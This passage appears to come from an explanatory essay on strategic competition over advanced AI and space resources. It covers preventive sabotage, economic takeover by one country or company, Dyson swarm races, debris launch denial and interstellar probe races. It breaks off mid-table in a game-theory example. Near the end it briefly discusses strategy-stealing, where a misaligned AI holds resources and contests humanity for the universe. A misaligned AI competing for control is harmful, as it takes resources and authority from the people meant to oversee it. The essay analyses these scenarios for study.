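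In the worked example, sabotage would keep the rival's chance of winning at 0.5. The rival would not have to trust a superintelligent leader's promises, because there would be no such leader. To reduce the risk of accidental escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states make clear in advance how they would respond to a threatening project. They also propose building data centres far from cities and using inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

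Sabotage could itself cause a war if it gave a large advantage to whoever struck first. Fearon showed that no peaceful division can last when that advantage is greater than what the two sides together would lose by fighting. Suppose that the prize is worth 1, that striking first raises a country's chance of winning it from 0.5 to 0.75, and that each side still loses 0.2 by fighting. Each country could then expect 0.55 from a surprise attack, so it would need at least that much to stay peaceful, and the two together would need 1.1, which is more than the whole prize. Fearon doubted that real crises are often this extreme, since even in July 1914 political considerations restrained leaders who believed strongly in striking first.

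Threats of sabotage might also be hard to keep up for long. Powell found that a state may choose war if deterring an opponent forever would be a greater burden than trying once to remove the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the stand-off to last for decades. They hope states will use the time to agree on ways to check each other's work.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience, and rejects the idea of great powers threatening to attack each other to enforce controls on AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience, and recommends that the United States prepare to withstand sudden advances by an adversary, whatever course AI development takes. In bargaining terms, a state that expected to survive its rival's breakthrough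 would have less to fear from waiting.

### How likely is an attack?

In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of racing to superintelligence: a country might lose the race, provoke a war, or win and then lose control of its AI. They also give reasons to doubt that a government would start a preventive war soon. Officials are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might fail to stop a rival's programme. And it is hard to imagine either the United States or China bombing a nuclear-armed country over research that looks harmless.

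They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take that risk again rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage.

Rendall and colleagues also describe how a race could lead to war without anyone planning a preventive attack. Governments might hand decisions about nuclear weapons to AI to react faster. Unlike missiles, AI is hard to count, so both sides might overestimate their chances. One side might enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already broken into its computers. China and the United States could already go to war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and a race would give both more reason to fight over it. All of this seems more likely to start a war in the near future than a dispute about other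 stars.

Another reason for doubt is that leaders care less about distant gains. Fearon's and Powell's results both require states to give enough weight to the future. In the worked example, an even chance of winning the prize is worth 0.5, and the immediate loss from war is 0.2. To a leader who discounts the future by 3% a year, the chance is worth only 0.2 if the prize will arrive in 31 years, so a later prize would not justify the war. Making the prize a thousand times larger extends this limit to about 265 years. The nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so a leader who discounted at this rate would never fight for another galaxy, but might fight over a Dyson swarm that engineers promised within decades.

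Discounting does much less to reduce the fear of domination, because a rival could use its new power as soon as it had it.

Another objection is that no country may ever get far enough ahead. Katzke and Futerman accept that if AI improved gradually, other states could keep up and nobody would gain a decisive strategic advantage. A small lead would also make it easier for the leader to compensate its rival for waiting. If waiting lowered the rival's chance of winning only from 0.5 to 0.45, and the two were bargaining over something on Earth, the leader might be able to make up for the loss with trade or technology.

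A government might also fail to notice a rival's lead, and so not attack over it, or it might attack over a lead that does not exist. Karl Mueller makes this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the research organisation RAND, where he argues that peace depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps suggests that the most dangerous time may be a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed is dangerous too, because it makes developers careless.

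The most important objection concerns nuclear weapons. In a chapter in the same collection, Fearon doubts that AGI would let any state safely invade a nuclear power. To disarm one, an attacker would have to find and destroy almost all of its weapons at once, with no chance to rehearse. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield might not protect the attacker, because the defender could smuggle bombs into its cities the way criminals smuggle drugs. Fearon thinks a sudden military advantage is too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack.

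If he is right, there is less reason for a preventive war both before and after one side builds superintelligence. Suppose that a nuclear war would do each country harm equal to 0.6 of the prize's value. If the rival attacked now with an even chance of winning the prize, its expected gain would be 0.5, leaving it 0.1 worse off on average. It would do better to wait, even if it expected to get none of the prize. Waiting would also be less frightening, because the rival's weapons would still protect it from conquest.

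The opponents in Kreps and colleagues' collection might still fight if a government wrongly believed that its deterrent was about to fail. Nuclear weapons are much better at protecting a country's territory than its share of space. A government can credibly threaten nuclear war against an invader, but it would struggle to convince anyone that it would sacrifice its own cities to stop a rival from mining asteroids. The leader might therefore never need to attack its rivals, who could remain safe on Earth while it took almost everything else.

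## Could one country or company take over the solar system?

A country might be able to take over the solar system without fighting for it. If its economy grew faster than everyone else's for long enough, its rivals would become too small to compete, and it could build in space on a scale none of them could match. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. Davidson calls his conclusions tentative, and he leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

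### How a lead could widen

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same rate, the ratio of their outputs stays the same, so a country with eight times its neighbour's output will still have eight times as much a century later.

Davidson thinks AGI could change this. A country could spend its output on AI and robots, which would do more work and so produce more output to spend on AI and robots. Growth would keep speeding up, and it would speed up sooner in a larger economy. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much. To show what would happen if it did, he uses this equation:

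Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's output at the start, Y(t) is its output after time t, and k is a constant. The country's growth rate at any moment is k times its output, so an economy eight times as large has eight times the growth rate. Output becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(kY₀). No real economy can do that, so the equation can only describe growth until some limit on technology or resources slows it.

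Suppose one country starts with eight times another's output, and the two neither trade nor copy each other. The table shows both countries as the leader approaches the moment when its output becomes infinite under the equation.

| Share of that time elapsed | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 8 to 1 |
| One half | 16 | 1.07 | 15 to 1 |
| Nine-tenths | 80 | 1.13 | 71 to 1 |
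| 99% | 800 | 1.14 | 701 to 1 |

While the leader grows tenfold, the follower grows by only 13%.

The same thing happens if the lead is much smaller at first. In another of Davidson's examples, the leader's economy is 50% larger than the follower's, which puts it 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of about 3% a year. If both countries follow the same path, the leader stays 14 years ahead, but its economy becomes larger relative to the follower's as growth speeds up. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as the follower's.

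### Trade, copying and precedent

Countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading while all the other countries kept trading with one another, they would start with three times its output and, according to the equation, have 21 times its output by the nine-tenths mark. A country or group of trading partners therefore has to start with more than half of the world's output to outgrow the rest of the world.

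Davidson thinks a lead in AI could let one country produce most of the world's output. He cites Britain, whose share rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If the United States' output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, it would produce about 73% of the total, and the same rise would give China 67%. This is weak evidence because it rests on one country's rise over four centuries. Davidson also says the United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output. But on his figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce only 50.5%, so the group would lose its majority if even Australia left.

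The leader would also struggle to cut itself off, because no country makes everything it needs. For example, chip factories depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and American engineers would have to rediscover how to build them. Davidson imagines a break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would keep its share of world output and could wait for its economy to recover. Recovery would take about 1.6 doublings, which is 19 months if output doubled every year but nearly half a century at today's pace. The leader might also avoid the loss by threatening to stop trading unless it got better terms, or by reducing its trade gradually.

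Davidson finds the next objection more convincing, which is that other countries can copy technology the leader has to invent. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States during their catch-up periods partly because they could adopt methods that already existed. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) reports that, across many fields, countries now rarely keep a technological lead for long.

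The leader would find it hard to prevent copying because its own companies would want to sell abroad. AI would be most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and workers, and most of these are outside any one country. Davidson gives the example of American AI telling workers in Germany how to convert existing factories to make robots, which would then build more robots there. To stop this, the American government would have to ban many profitable sales, and American companies might lose business to Chinese rivals.

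He can imagine two groups making that effort. One is a small faction that has seized power in the leading country and uses obedient AI to run its government and economy. The other is an alliance that wants to outgrow its ideological opponents, perhaps by extending today's export controls on AI chips.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks Davidson gives copying too much weight. Engineers can take months or years to reverse-engineer a rival's product. If AI made the leader's progress a hundred times faster, a product would be obsolete long before human engineers finished copying it. Spying would also become harder once AI systems, rather than people, held the important secrets.

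Davidson replied that other countries would also have capable AI, which would speed up copying as much as invention. He accepted that a rival six months behind might fall too far back to copy well. But he expected that AI progress would eventually level off and that the rival would then have AI about as good as the leader's.

The disagreement therefore turns on how much industry the leader could build in the meantime. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the one that starts first is larger by a factor of

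2^(head start ÷ doubling time)

A six-month head start makes the leader's industry 1.4 times as large as a rival's if industry doubles every year, which is the rate Binder estimated for a fully automated economy. If industry doubles every month, the same head start makes it 64 times as large.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, Sytsma (2026) built a formal model of this contest. It tracks the gaps between two economies in how good their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Across thousands of simulations with different assumptions, either copying and the slow pace of investment eroded the lead, or even a modest lead grew into extreme dominance.

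In Sytsma's model, the lead could grow even if AI did not improve itself. A country that used AI more widely could learn more from using it or spend the extra income on hardware. A follower had a good chance of stopping the lead from growing in these ways if it acted while the gap was small, but little chance once AI was rapidly improving itself. The model assumes that AGI can replace human workers perfectly and that nobody loses control of it, so it shows what could happen under favourable conditions but cannot be used to estimate how likely either result is.

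The last objection Davidson considers is that outgrowing the world would set a dangerous precedent. If 100 people each control an equal share of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks the objection fails if a shared ideology holds the bloc together, or if the bloc is a single country whose government can stop anyone from breaking away. It seems stronger against an alliance of countries, since no government has authority over them all.

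### Making a lead permanent

Even a country that outgrew the world might not stay ahead. Its growth would slow as it ran out of technology to discover, and other countries would catch up. In the example of the 14-year lead, the follower would reach the same technological limit 14 years later.

A country or company in the lead could claim unowned resources in space before its rivals caught up. Davidson argues that a country with 90% of the world's output might take 90% of the solar system and keep that share even after its rivals had learned everything it knew. In that case, the country would have become dominant through growth on Earth, and its claims in space would make that dominance permanent.

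A country could become dominant through space only by taking a larger share of the resources there than it already had on Earth. If a country with 60% of the world's output took 60% of the Sun's energy, the balance of power would stay the same. If it could take more than 90% by arriving first, it would become dominant. Davidson finds this plausible but does not try to settle the question. Rivals who expected it would have reason to resist, unless the leading country could convince them that it would respect their independence.

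An enormous economy does not automatically bring control over other countries. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to either because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson replied that an economic lead on the scale he describes would bring a technological lead, which might eventually let the leader disable those weapons. A country with most of its industry in space would also have less to lose from a nuclear attack on Earth. The leader would have little need for either advantage if it only wanted the rest of the solar system, because its rivals could hardly defend that with nuclear threats.

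### Could a company do it?

Davidson thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but he does not rule it out. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating its own research first, then buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its competitors.

It would then have to build more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than everyone else put together before another company caught up. Davidson puts the world's stock at about $400 trillion. He supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months to expand it. If the capital could double itself every month, it would grow to

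$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

At Binder's rate of one doubling a year, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months, and it would need to keep its monopoly for almost nine years to reach $400 trillion. The starting sum is also large, at about 60 times what SpaceX invested in AI and its space division in 2025.

Davidson originally thought monthly doubling was unlikely, since he expected physical capital to double about once a year just after AGI. He later decided that the forecast should start only after AI had finished its burst of self-improvement. By then the company would have more powerful AI and would have had longer to experiment with robots, so he thought its chances were better.

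One physical limit on such growth is energy payback time, the time a power source takes to produce the energy needed to build it. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to build and produces 10 megajoules a day, so it produces the energy used to build it in ten days. An economy that runs on such panels cannot grow faster than the panels can replace themselves. Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, report that Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double within weeks. Monthly doubling therefore looks physically possible for power supply, but an economy also needs mines, chip factories and everything else in Binder's yearly estimate.

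The company would need help too. It could build chips faster by working with ASML, but ASML could demand a large share of the profits or wait a few months and make a deal with a competitor instead. Kokotajlo thinks a company with superintelligence could get around this by buying ASML, hiring away its staff or going to its suppliers. Davidson doubts that this would be quick, because ASML built its factories from many years' worth of its suppliers' output.

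Governments would also have strong reasons to intervene, since a company could turn that much industry into military power. Davidson concludes that a company could outgrow the rest of the world but probably would not.

### How fast could a Dyson swarm grow?

A company or country that could not outgrow the rest of the world on Earth might still do so by expanding into space. Jordan Stone, who studies space governance, divides the competition for the long-run future into three stages. In the first, somebody might gain control of Earth through the most powerful AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, somebody might gain control of the solar system in the second stage by building a Dyson swarm. If that does not happen, the competition moves on to other stars in the third.

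Stone guesses that the first stage has about a 70% chance of settling who controls the future and the second about 30%. He gives the third, a race to the stars, almost no chance, because whoever controlled the Sun's energy could launch spacecraft sooner and stop other people's.

His worry about the second stage comes from the way a swarm would grow, which Armstrong and Sandberg modelled in their plan to take Mercury apart. They assumed that:

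- collectors would deliver a third of the sunlight they caught as useful power
- a tenth of that power would go into launching material off Mercury, at nine megajoules per kilogram
- half of the material would be suitable for collectors
- turning it into collectors and moving them into place would take five years.

On these figures, one square metre of collector would deliver about 3,000 watts. A tenth of that power could launch roughly a tonne of rock a year, and the usable half of the rock would make about 135 square metres of new collector. The five-year wait slows growth, but the swarm's power would still double about every eight months. The machines would use up Mercury in 31 years, removing most of it in the last four.

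This growth rate is less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. Armstrong and Sandberg mention that builders might struggle to cool Mercury's core, but the waste heat from the work would be a much larger problem. Launching the whole planet would take about 3 × 10³⁰ joules, and the machines would use more than half of that in the final year. Launching uses only a tenth of the power, so total power use that year would average about 6 × 10²³ watts. If 1% of that ended up as heat on Mercury, the ground would become about as hot as the surface of the Sun. The machines would have to do nearly all the processing elsewhere or work much more slowly.

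Stone expects builders to mine asteroids instead, which would spread the heat over many places. He thinks construction could begin between 2035 and 2060 and would take between 20 and 60 years. When Kokotajlo asked where that range came from, Stone said it was a subjective opinion based mostly on his own unpublished version of Armstrong and Sandberg's model.

Stone also claims that 0.1% of a Dyson swarm would produce 700 million times more energy than Earth, but the Sun's output does not support that number. A thousandth of that output is 3.8 × 10²³ watts, which is tens of billions of times the power humanity uses and about 2.2 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Stone's figure is therefore much too low if he means the energy people use, and much too high if he means the sunlight Earth receives.

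His related claim does fit the model. He says that a builder who had completed 0.1% of a swarm would already have spent at least 80% of the time needed to finish it. Growing from 0.1% to the whole swarm takes ten doublings. At eight months each, they would take about seven of the 36 years needed for Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm, a total that includes the last five years of processing.

Denain and Ho complain that people who predict Dyson swarms soon after superintelligence have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but hardly at all about how difficult a swarm would be to build. They think researchers should design such projects in detail and state what they assume about the AI available. Until somebody does, estimates like Stone's rest on a short sketch from 2013.

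### What a head start would be worth

Stone argues that a small head start could decide who controls the Sun. In his example, the first builder has about five times as much energy as the second near the end of construction. At one doubling every eight months, a lead of about 20 months would produce that gap.

A fivefold lead would not give the first builder everything. If the two builders left each other alone, the second would still end up with a sixth of the Sun's output, which is trillions of times as much power as humanity uses now. The first would have to take hostile action to gain full control. Stone suggests that it could use its extra energy to destroy the other swarm. It could also place its collectors closer to the Sun, where they would shade the ones further out. Each builder would then have reason to move inwards until its machines could not withstand the heat, and the one with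 the better design might win.

Stone also thinks catching up would be expensive for latecomers. He estimates that the first builder's collectors would cover about 80 times their original area after four years and 150 times after five. If the first builder had invested $500 million, a rival who started four years later would need $40 billion to match it, and one who started five years later would need $75 billion. He adds that even a rival with enough money might not be able to manufacture and launch so much equipment in time.

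These sums do not look impossible for a large country, and they would be easier to afford if industry on Earth were growing quickly. If the rival's economy doubled every year, it would grow 16-fold in those four years, so $40 billion would take up only five times the share of its output that $500 million did at the start. But a longer delay would be much harder to make up. After ten years of growth at the rate in Armstrong and Sandberg's model, the rival would need about $9 trillion.

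Much therefore depends on how soon rivals would notice. Stone suggests that a builder could disguise the early work as asteroid mining, since miners would need solar panels anyway and people on Earth would struggle to see thin collectors far away. He gives this only about a 20% chance of working, and even then not for long.

Even that may be generous, because another critic of Stone's argument pointed out that most of the necessary technology does not exist and that only separate, poorly funded groups are working on it. Developing it quickly would take a joint effort larger than the Apollo programme and impossible to hide. A successful swarm would also be hard to hide as it grew, because its machines would eventually release almost all the energy they used as heat. Once it captured 0.1% of the Sun's output, it would give off far more heat than Earth does. A builder could hide the project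 most easily in its first few years, when a rival who discovered it could still catch up fairly cheaply.

In Stone's takeover scenario, one or two companies come to dominate asteroid mining, and one of them starts using its mines to build solar panels. That company is about five years ahead of everyone else because it already owns the equipment and has claimed the best asteroids. SpaceX's dominance of the launch market would put it in a good position to start such a business, though carrying cargo to orbit is only the first step.

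### Growth on Earth might settle it first

Kokotajlo, writing online as kokotajlod, objects that Stone pays too much attention to the swarm. He argues that anyone who could build self-replicating industry in space could presumably build it on Earth too, and that everyone with the technology would be racing to expand their economy. He agrees that a one-year head start would be decisive, but he doesn't expect one for that reason, because waiting a year would be like the United States choosing not to grow for a century. In his interview with Moorhouse, Binder likewise argues that competition would make it hard for countries to hold back their growth.

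Kokotajlo also thinks construction could be much faster than Stone expects. He calculates that, ignoring problems such as heat, a small colony whose industry doubled every month could take Mercury apart in about four years. Faster doubling would make any gap between builders matter more, but it would also give a leader on Earth more reason to move into space as soon as it could.

Davidson similarly suspects that there is so much room for growth on Earth that a leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage without going into space. His equation supports this. Humanity's energy use would have to grow roughly 10,000-fold to match the sunlight that strikes Earth, and if the leader in the earlier example grew that much, its output would be about 70,000 times the follower's. Waste heat would stop the leader's growth before then, but a far smaller expansion would be enough for a decisive advantage.

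That result depends on growth speeding up and on the follower being unable to copy the leader. If both economies doubled every year and one started a year earlier, the leader would never be more than twice as large, and either could still win when they reached space.

Stone replied that a weaker country could overtake the strongest economy on Earth by moving into space earlier. It might already own mines and factories there, or its rivals might be too busy competing for survival at home. He accepted that the second stage might not matter much. Kokotajlo and Davidson seem to have the stronger argument, because a country rich enough to outgrow the world could usually also afford to start a swarm first. A country without a lead on Earth could gain a lasting one in space only if the leading economies spent years ignoring a project that threatened them.

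### Could the first to leave close the door?

A country with only a small lead might make it permanent by stopping anyone else from following it into space. One way would be to fill the region around Earth with debris. Moorhouse examines this danger in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025).

He begins with the chance that a rocket hits something on its way out. The expected number of destructive collisions is

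E = nσvT

where n is the number of dangerous fragments in each cubic metre of space, σ is the area that the rocket presents to them, v is their speed relative to the rocket, and T is the time it spends among them. The chance that the rocket gets through is e^(−E), which is close to 1 when E is small.

Moorhouse estimates the danger from satellites. If an active satellite could not steer out of the way, it would suffer a destructive collision roughly once in 1,000 to 10,000 years. This works out at about 10⁻¹¹ such collisions per square metre per second. A rocket that presents 100 square metres and spends 500 seconds in the crowded region would therefore expect

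10⁻¹¹ × 100 × 500 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ collisions

That is one destructive collision in every two million launches. Satellites face much more danger than rockets because they stay among the debris for years, while a rocket leaving Earth crosses it in minutes. Moorhouse compares the rocket to someone running across a fast road, and the satellite to someone driving along it for days.

The risk would rise if debris set off Kessler syndrome, a chain reaction in which each collision produces fragments that cause more collisions. Moorhouse gives Kessler syndrome about a 25% chance by the end of the century. He thinks it would be more likely than not within ten years of an industrial explosion if companies and governments ignored disposal rules and did not get much better at avoiding or removing debris.

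Even then, rockets could probably still leave. In a pessimistic case, Moorhouse assumes that space becomes 500,000 times as dangerous as it is today. Each rocket would then suffer an average of 0.25 destructive collisions, and 78% would get through. One successful departure would take about 1.28 launches on average, which would raise the cost by roughly 28%. Satellites in low orbit would fare far worse because they would remain exposed to collisions.

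Debris released on purpose could be more dangerous than debris from an accidental chain reaction. A rocket's chance of getting through falls exponentially as the expected number of destructive collisions rises. If that number were ten, only about one launch in 22,000 would succeed, so sending more rockets would be hopeless.

Moorhouse became less worried about this after considering shields. If shields stopped 99% of the fragments that would otherwise destroy a rocket, the expected number of destructive collisions per launch would fall from ten to 0.1, and about 90% of launches would succeed. The International Space Station uses shields with a thin outer layer that breaks up fast-moving fragments before they reach the main wall. The pieces then spread out and hit a much larger area with much less force. Moorhouse estimates that a similar shield could protect a rocket about the size of SpaceX's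 Falcon 9 without making it impractically heavy, though he is unsure how well it would work against the worst kinds of debris.

A country that tried to seal off space with debris would face other difficulties too. It could not easily hide the launches, and it would have to keep adding debris because drag from the upper atmosphere brings small fragments back to Earth. Other countries could attack its launch sites or rush their own spacecraft through before the debris blocked the way. A country strong enough to defeat all of them would have little need for the debris.

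Moorhouse concludes that rockets would probably be able to get through eventually. He is more worried about losing the satellites governments use to detect missile launches and check that rivals obey arms control agreements, because their loss could make a nuclear first strike more tempting. He recommends inspecting what rockets carry and strengthening limits on weapons that destroy satellites.

He did not study other ways to keep rivals on Earth, such as sabotaging launch sites or shooting down rockets, and he warns that these could work much better than debris. A first mover might not need to block rivals at all, because if its industry in space grew fast enough, it could claim most of the solar system while everyone else was still free to leave Earth.

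## Who would win a race to the stars, and how much would it waste?

Stone thinks there is almost no chance of a race to the stars, because he expects somebody to take control before one could begin. But rivals might share the solar system, either because nobody could take all of it or because they agreed to divide it. Each would then have enough energy to launch probes. Unless they had also agreed about the stars, each star would go to whoever reached it first.

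### How fast a probe can go

A rival preparing to launch must decide how much of its material to make into probes and how much to use as fuel. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) derives the resulting speed if engineers can convert matter into energy without loss.

Suppose a rival owns a mass R, makes a fraction f of it into probes and turns the rest into energy. Since a mass m contains energy mc², where c is the speed of light, the energy available is

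(1 − f)Rc²

The probes have a total mass of fR, and accelerating them to a speed v takes

(γ − 1)fRc², where γ = 1 ÷ √(1 − v²/c²)

The number γ is 1 for an object at rest and grows without limit as the object approaches the speed of light. Setting the two energies equal gives γ = 1/f, and solving for the speed gives

v = c√(1 − f²)

The table shows what this means for a journey of 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of the Milky Way.

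| Share of resources made into probes | Speed | Arrival after a light signal sent at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.866c | 15,470 years |
| 0.1 | 0.995c | 504 years |
| 0.01 | 0.99995c | 5 years |

A rival that cuts the share from a half to a tenth gives up four-fifths of its probes and travels only 15% faster. Each further increase in speed requires a greater sacrifice and saves less time.

A real launch would take more energy, because the probes have to stop when they arrive. With a perfect rocket, which turns all its fuel into light, a probe must set out with 3.7 times the mass of its payload if it travels at 0.866c, and 20 times if it travels at 0.995c. By Sandberg's formula, a fusion rocket would need about 64,000 times the payload's mass at the lower speed and 84 billion times at the higher one. A probe could avoid carrying so much fuel if it braked with a magnetic sail or, on the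 longest journeys, let the expansion of the universe slow it down.

Dust and gas between the stars also limit how fast a probe can safely travel, however much fuel it has. At 0.866c, a dust grain weighing 2.5 millionths of a gram would strike with the energy of about 50 kilograms of TNT. Sandberg assumes that a probe cannot survive an impact with more energy than the chemical bonds that hold it together. On that assumption, a 30-gram probe made of something as strong as diamond could not safely exceed 0.13c if it might meet such a grain, whereas a 30-kilogram probe could reach about 0.995c. Gas heats the probe. A one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at a γ of about 12, though a long, thin probe could go faster.

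### Why the richer side wins

Below that speed limit, even a small advantage in resources could decide the race. Suppose two rivals send identical probes to the same stars. The poorer one turns half its resources into probes and uses the rest as fuel, so its probes travel at 0.866c. If the other is 1% richer and uses the extra as fuel, its probes travel at 0.869c, arrive first at every star along the way, and cross the galaxy 377 years sooner.

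The poorer side could respond by giving up most of its targets. Suppose it has half its rival's resources and sends probes to only a quarter of the stars. It can then turn an eighth of its resources into probes and reach a γ of 8. If the richer side has spread its resources evenly over all the stars, with the same mass of probes per star as the poorer side, its γ is only 4 and it loses that quarter.

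But if the richer side can see what its rival is doing, it can spend slightly more than half of its resources on the contested quarter and win there as well, which leaves enough to collect the uncontested stars. Sandberg therefore finds that the richer side takes everything if both sides can see each other's plans. If they cannot, the poorer side can win some stars by hiding its choices or making them at random.

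The speed limit also helps the poorer side. Once both sides' probes travel as fast as possible, the richer side can no longer arrive earlier by spending more. It can only send more probes and hope that one gets through when its rival's fail. Sandberg compares these extra probes to lottery tickets.

A lead gained this way could become permanent, because a group far enough ahead could settle distant galaxies before those galaxies moved out of everyone else's reach.

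### When to leave

The first probe to leave may not be the first to arrive. If a probe travelling at speed v₁ leaves today and a faster one travelling at v₂ leaves after a delay d, the later probe arrives first over a distance L when

L/v₁ − L/v₂ > d

Raising a probe's speed from 0.1c to 0.2c cuts the journey to a star ten light-years away from 100 years to 50, so it is worth waiting up to 50 years for the better engine. Over a billion light-years, travelling at 0.51c instead of 0.5c saves 39 million years. Over that distance at close to the speed of light, it is worth waiting up to a year for a speed increase of one part in a billion.

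Rivals who cared only about distant galaxies would have good reason to wait until their technology had stopped improving. But then the richer side would win, as it does whenever both sides have equal technology and can see each other's plans. Sandberg concludes that the weaker side may do better by launching early and in secret.

The side with fewer resources would need a longer head start to win a more distant star. A rival with 1% more resources would gain about two weeks over ten light-years and 377 years over 100,000 light-years, so a secret launch would have to come at least that much earlier. Hiding a launch for centuries seems implausible if the rivals share a solar system, so secrecy would help mainly with the nearest stars.

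Those stars could matter for more than their number, because their new owner could use them as fuel. In one of Sandberg's examples, one group has 80% of the solar system's resources and sends probes straight to a destination 200 light-years away, arriving after 240 years. The weaker group's probes would take 361 years by the same direct route. If the weaker group first spreads to nearby stars and burns what it finds, it can arrive in 214 years. For this to work, it has to gather resources for at least seven years but no more than 40.

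That example assumes that stars are spread evenly through space and that settlers can use them immediately. But the weaker group's ships would take almost eight years to reach even the nearest star, and Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that settlers would need about 40 years to put a new system to use. The strategy would therefore fail over 200 light-years, though it could still work over much longer distances. The richer group could also defeat the strategy by claiming the nearby stars itself, and Sandberg calls failing to do so a major strategic mistake.

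### Burning the cosmic commons

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) describes how a race like this could waste some of the resources at stake. In its model, ships land at stars, build up industry and launch more ships. Nobody enforces property rights over empty stars, so whoever lands first keeps them. Settlers differ in how they live, and those who want to stay and build something lasting fall behind. After enough generations, the settlers at the frontier are descended from those who moved on fastest.

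These settlers put enormous effort into ships. At the frontier, on average, only one of the ships launched from a star survives to settle another. Suppose a star launches a trillion ships and one gets through. If engineers made ships that could travel twice as far at the same risk, one in a million would survive the original journey. The settlers would therefore be willing to put up to a million times as many resources into each ship.

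In Hanson's model, settlers in a hurry ignore anything that takes too long to exploit, which might include most of a star's light. He compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the kindling but leaves "slow-burning trunks mostly untouched". It suited his purpose for much of the material to remain, because he wanted to know whether settlers could have passed through our part of the galaxy without leaving obvious signs.

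Hanson mentions that a slower wave of settlers with different aims might follow and use what the faster settlers leave behind. He did not model this in any detail, and he suggested studying property rights and other kinds of coordination between colonies. In a later essay, Hanson (2008) wrote that our descendants' behaviour would depend on how strongly they coordinated during a crucial era.

Ord used to think Hanson was probably right that uncoordinated settlement would squander most of the galaxy's resources. In 2026 he wrote that, after looking into the question, he had lowered his credence to about 30%. One reason was that Hanson's papers contain no estimate of the fraction that would be lost. Ord pointed out that it could be less than a millionth if settlers used only the starlight emitted during the race. Probes could cross the galaxy in little more than 100,000 years, about a hundred-thousandth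 of the Sun's lifetime.

Ord also doubts that evolution would have time to work. Settlers could probably reach every star in the galaxy in one or two hops, leaving few generations in which the fastest could crowd out the rest. He thinks this is less certain for travel between galaxies.

Sandberg's figures suggest that speed alone would waste little. By his method, the mass of one solar system could send about 54,000 tonnes of probes towards each of 10²² stars at a γ of 3.7. (He gives a tenth of that amount, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Even a γ of 100 million, far more than a probe made of ordinary matter could survive, would take about 100 million times as much mass as a γ of 2. If the slower launch used a whole solar system, the faster one would use 0.04% of the stars in the Milky Way.

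### What a contest would cost

Ord was contributing to an argument between the computer engineer Wei Dai and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that began with *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*. Strategy-stealing is the idea that a group with most of the world's resources can keep its share by copying its rivals' strategies. *The strategy-stealing assumption* explains that if people controlled 99% of resources and misaligned AI controlled 1%, people might hope to end up with 99% of the universe.

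Dai objected that this works only if one side's loss is always the other's gain. If rivals can burn resources to gain a larger share, they can all end up worse off. Greenblatt replied that a tiny fraction of anyone's resources would probably be enough to send a huge number of probes at almost maximum speed, so burning more would not help. He added that he had not looked into it seriously. Dai answered that even if extra speed was useless, a rival could still gain by sending more ships, including warships.

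Dai illustrated this with a simple game. Two rivals each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. If one spends an amount a and the other spends b, the first ends up with

(0.5 − a) + a ÷ (a + b)

The first term is what it has left of the old galaxy, and the second is its share of the new one. Spending more reduces the first term at a rate of 1 and increases the second at a rate of b ÷ (a + b)². It stops spending more when the two rates are equal. The rivals are in the same position, so a = b, which gives 1 ÷ 4a = 1 and a = 0.25. Each spends half of what it owns, gets half of the new galaxy and ends up with 0.75. Each would have ended up with 1 if they had split the new galaxy without a contest.

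This result depends on how strongly spending affects the outcome. Suppose the first rival's share is instead

aʳ ÷ (aʳ + bʳ)

When r is 1, this is Dai's game. When r is close to 0, the rivals get nearly equal shares whatever they spend. The same calculation gives r ÷ 4a = 1, so each rival spends r/4.

| r | Each spends | Each ends up with | Share of the two galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
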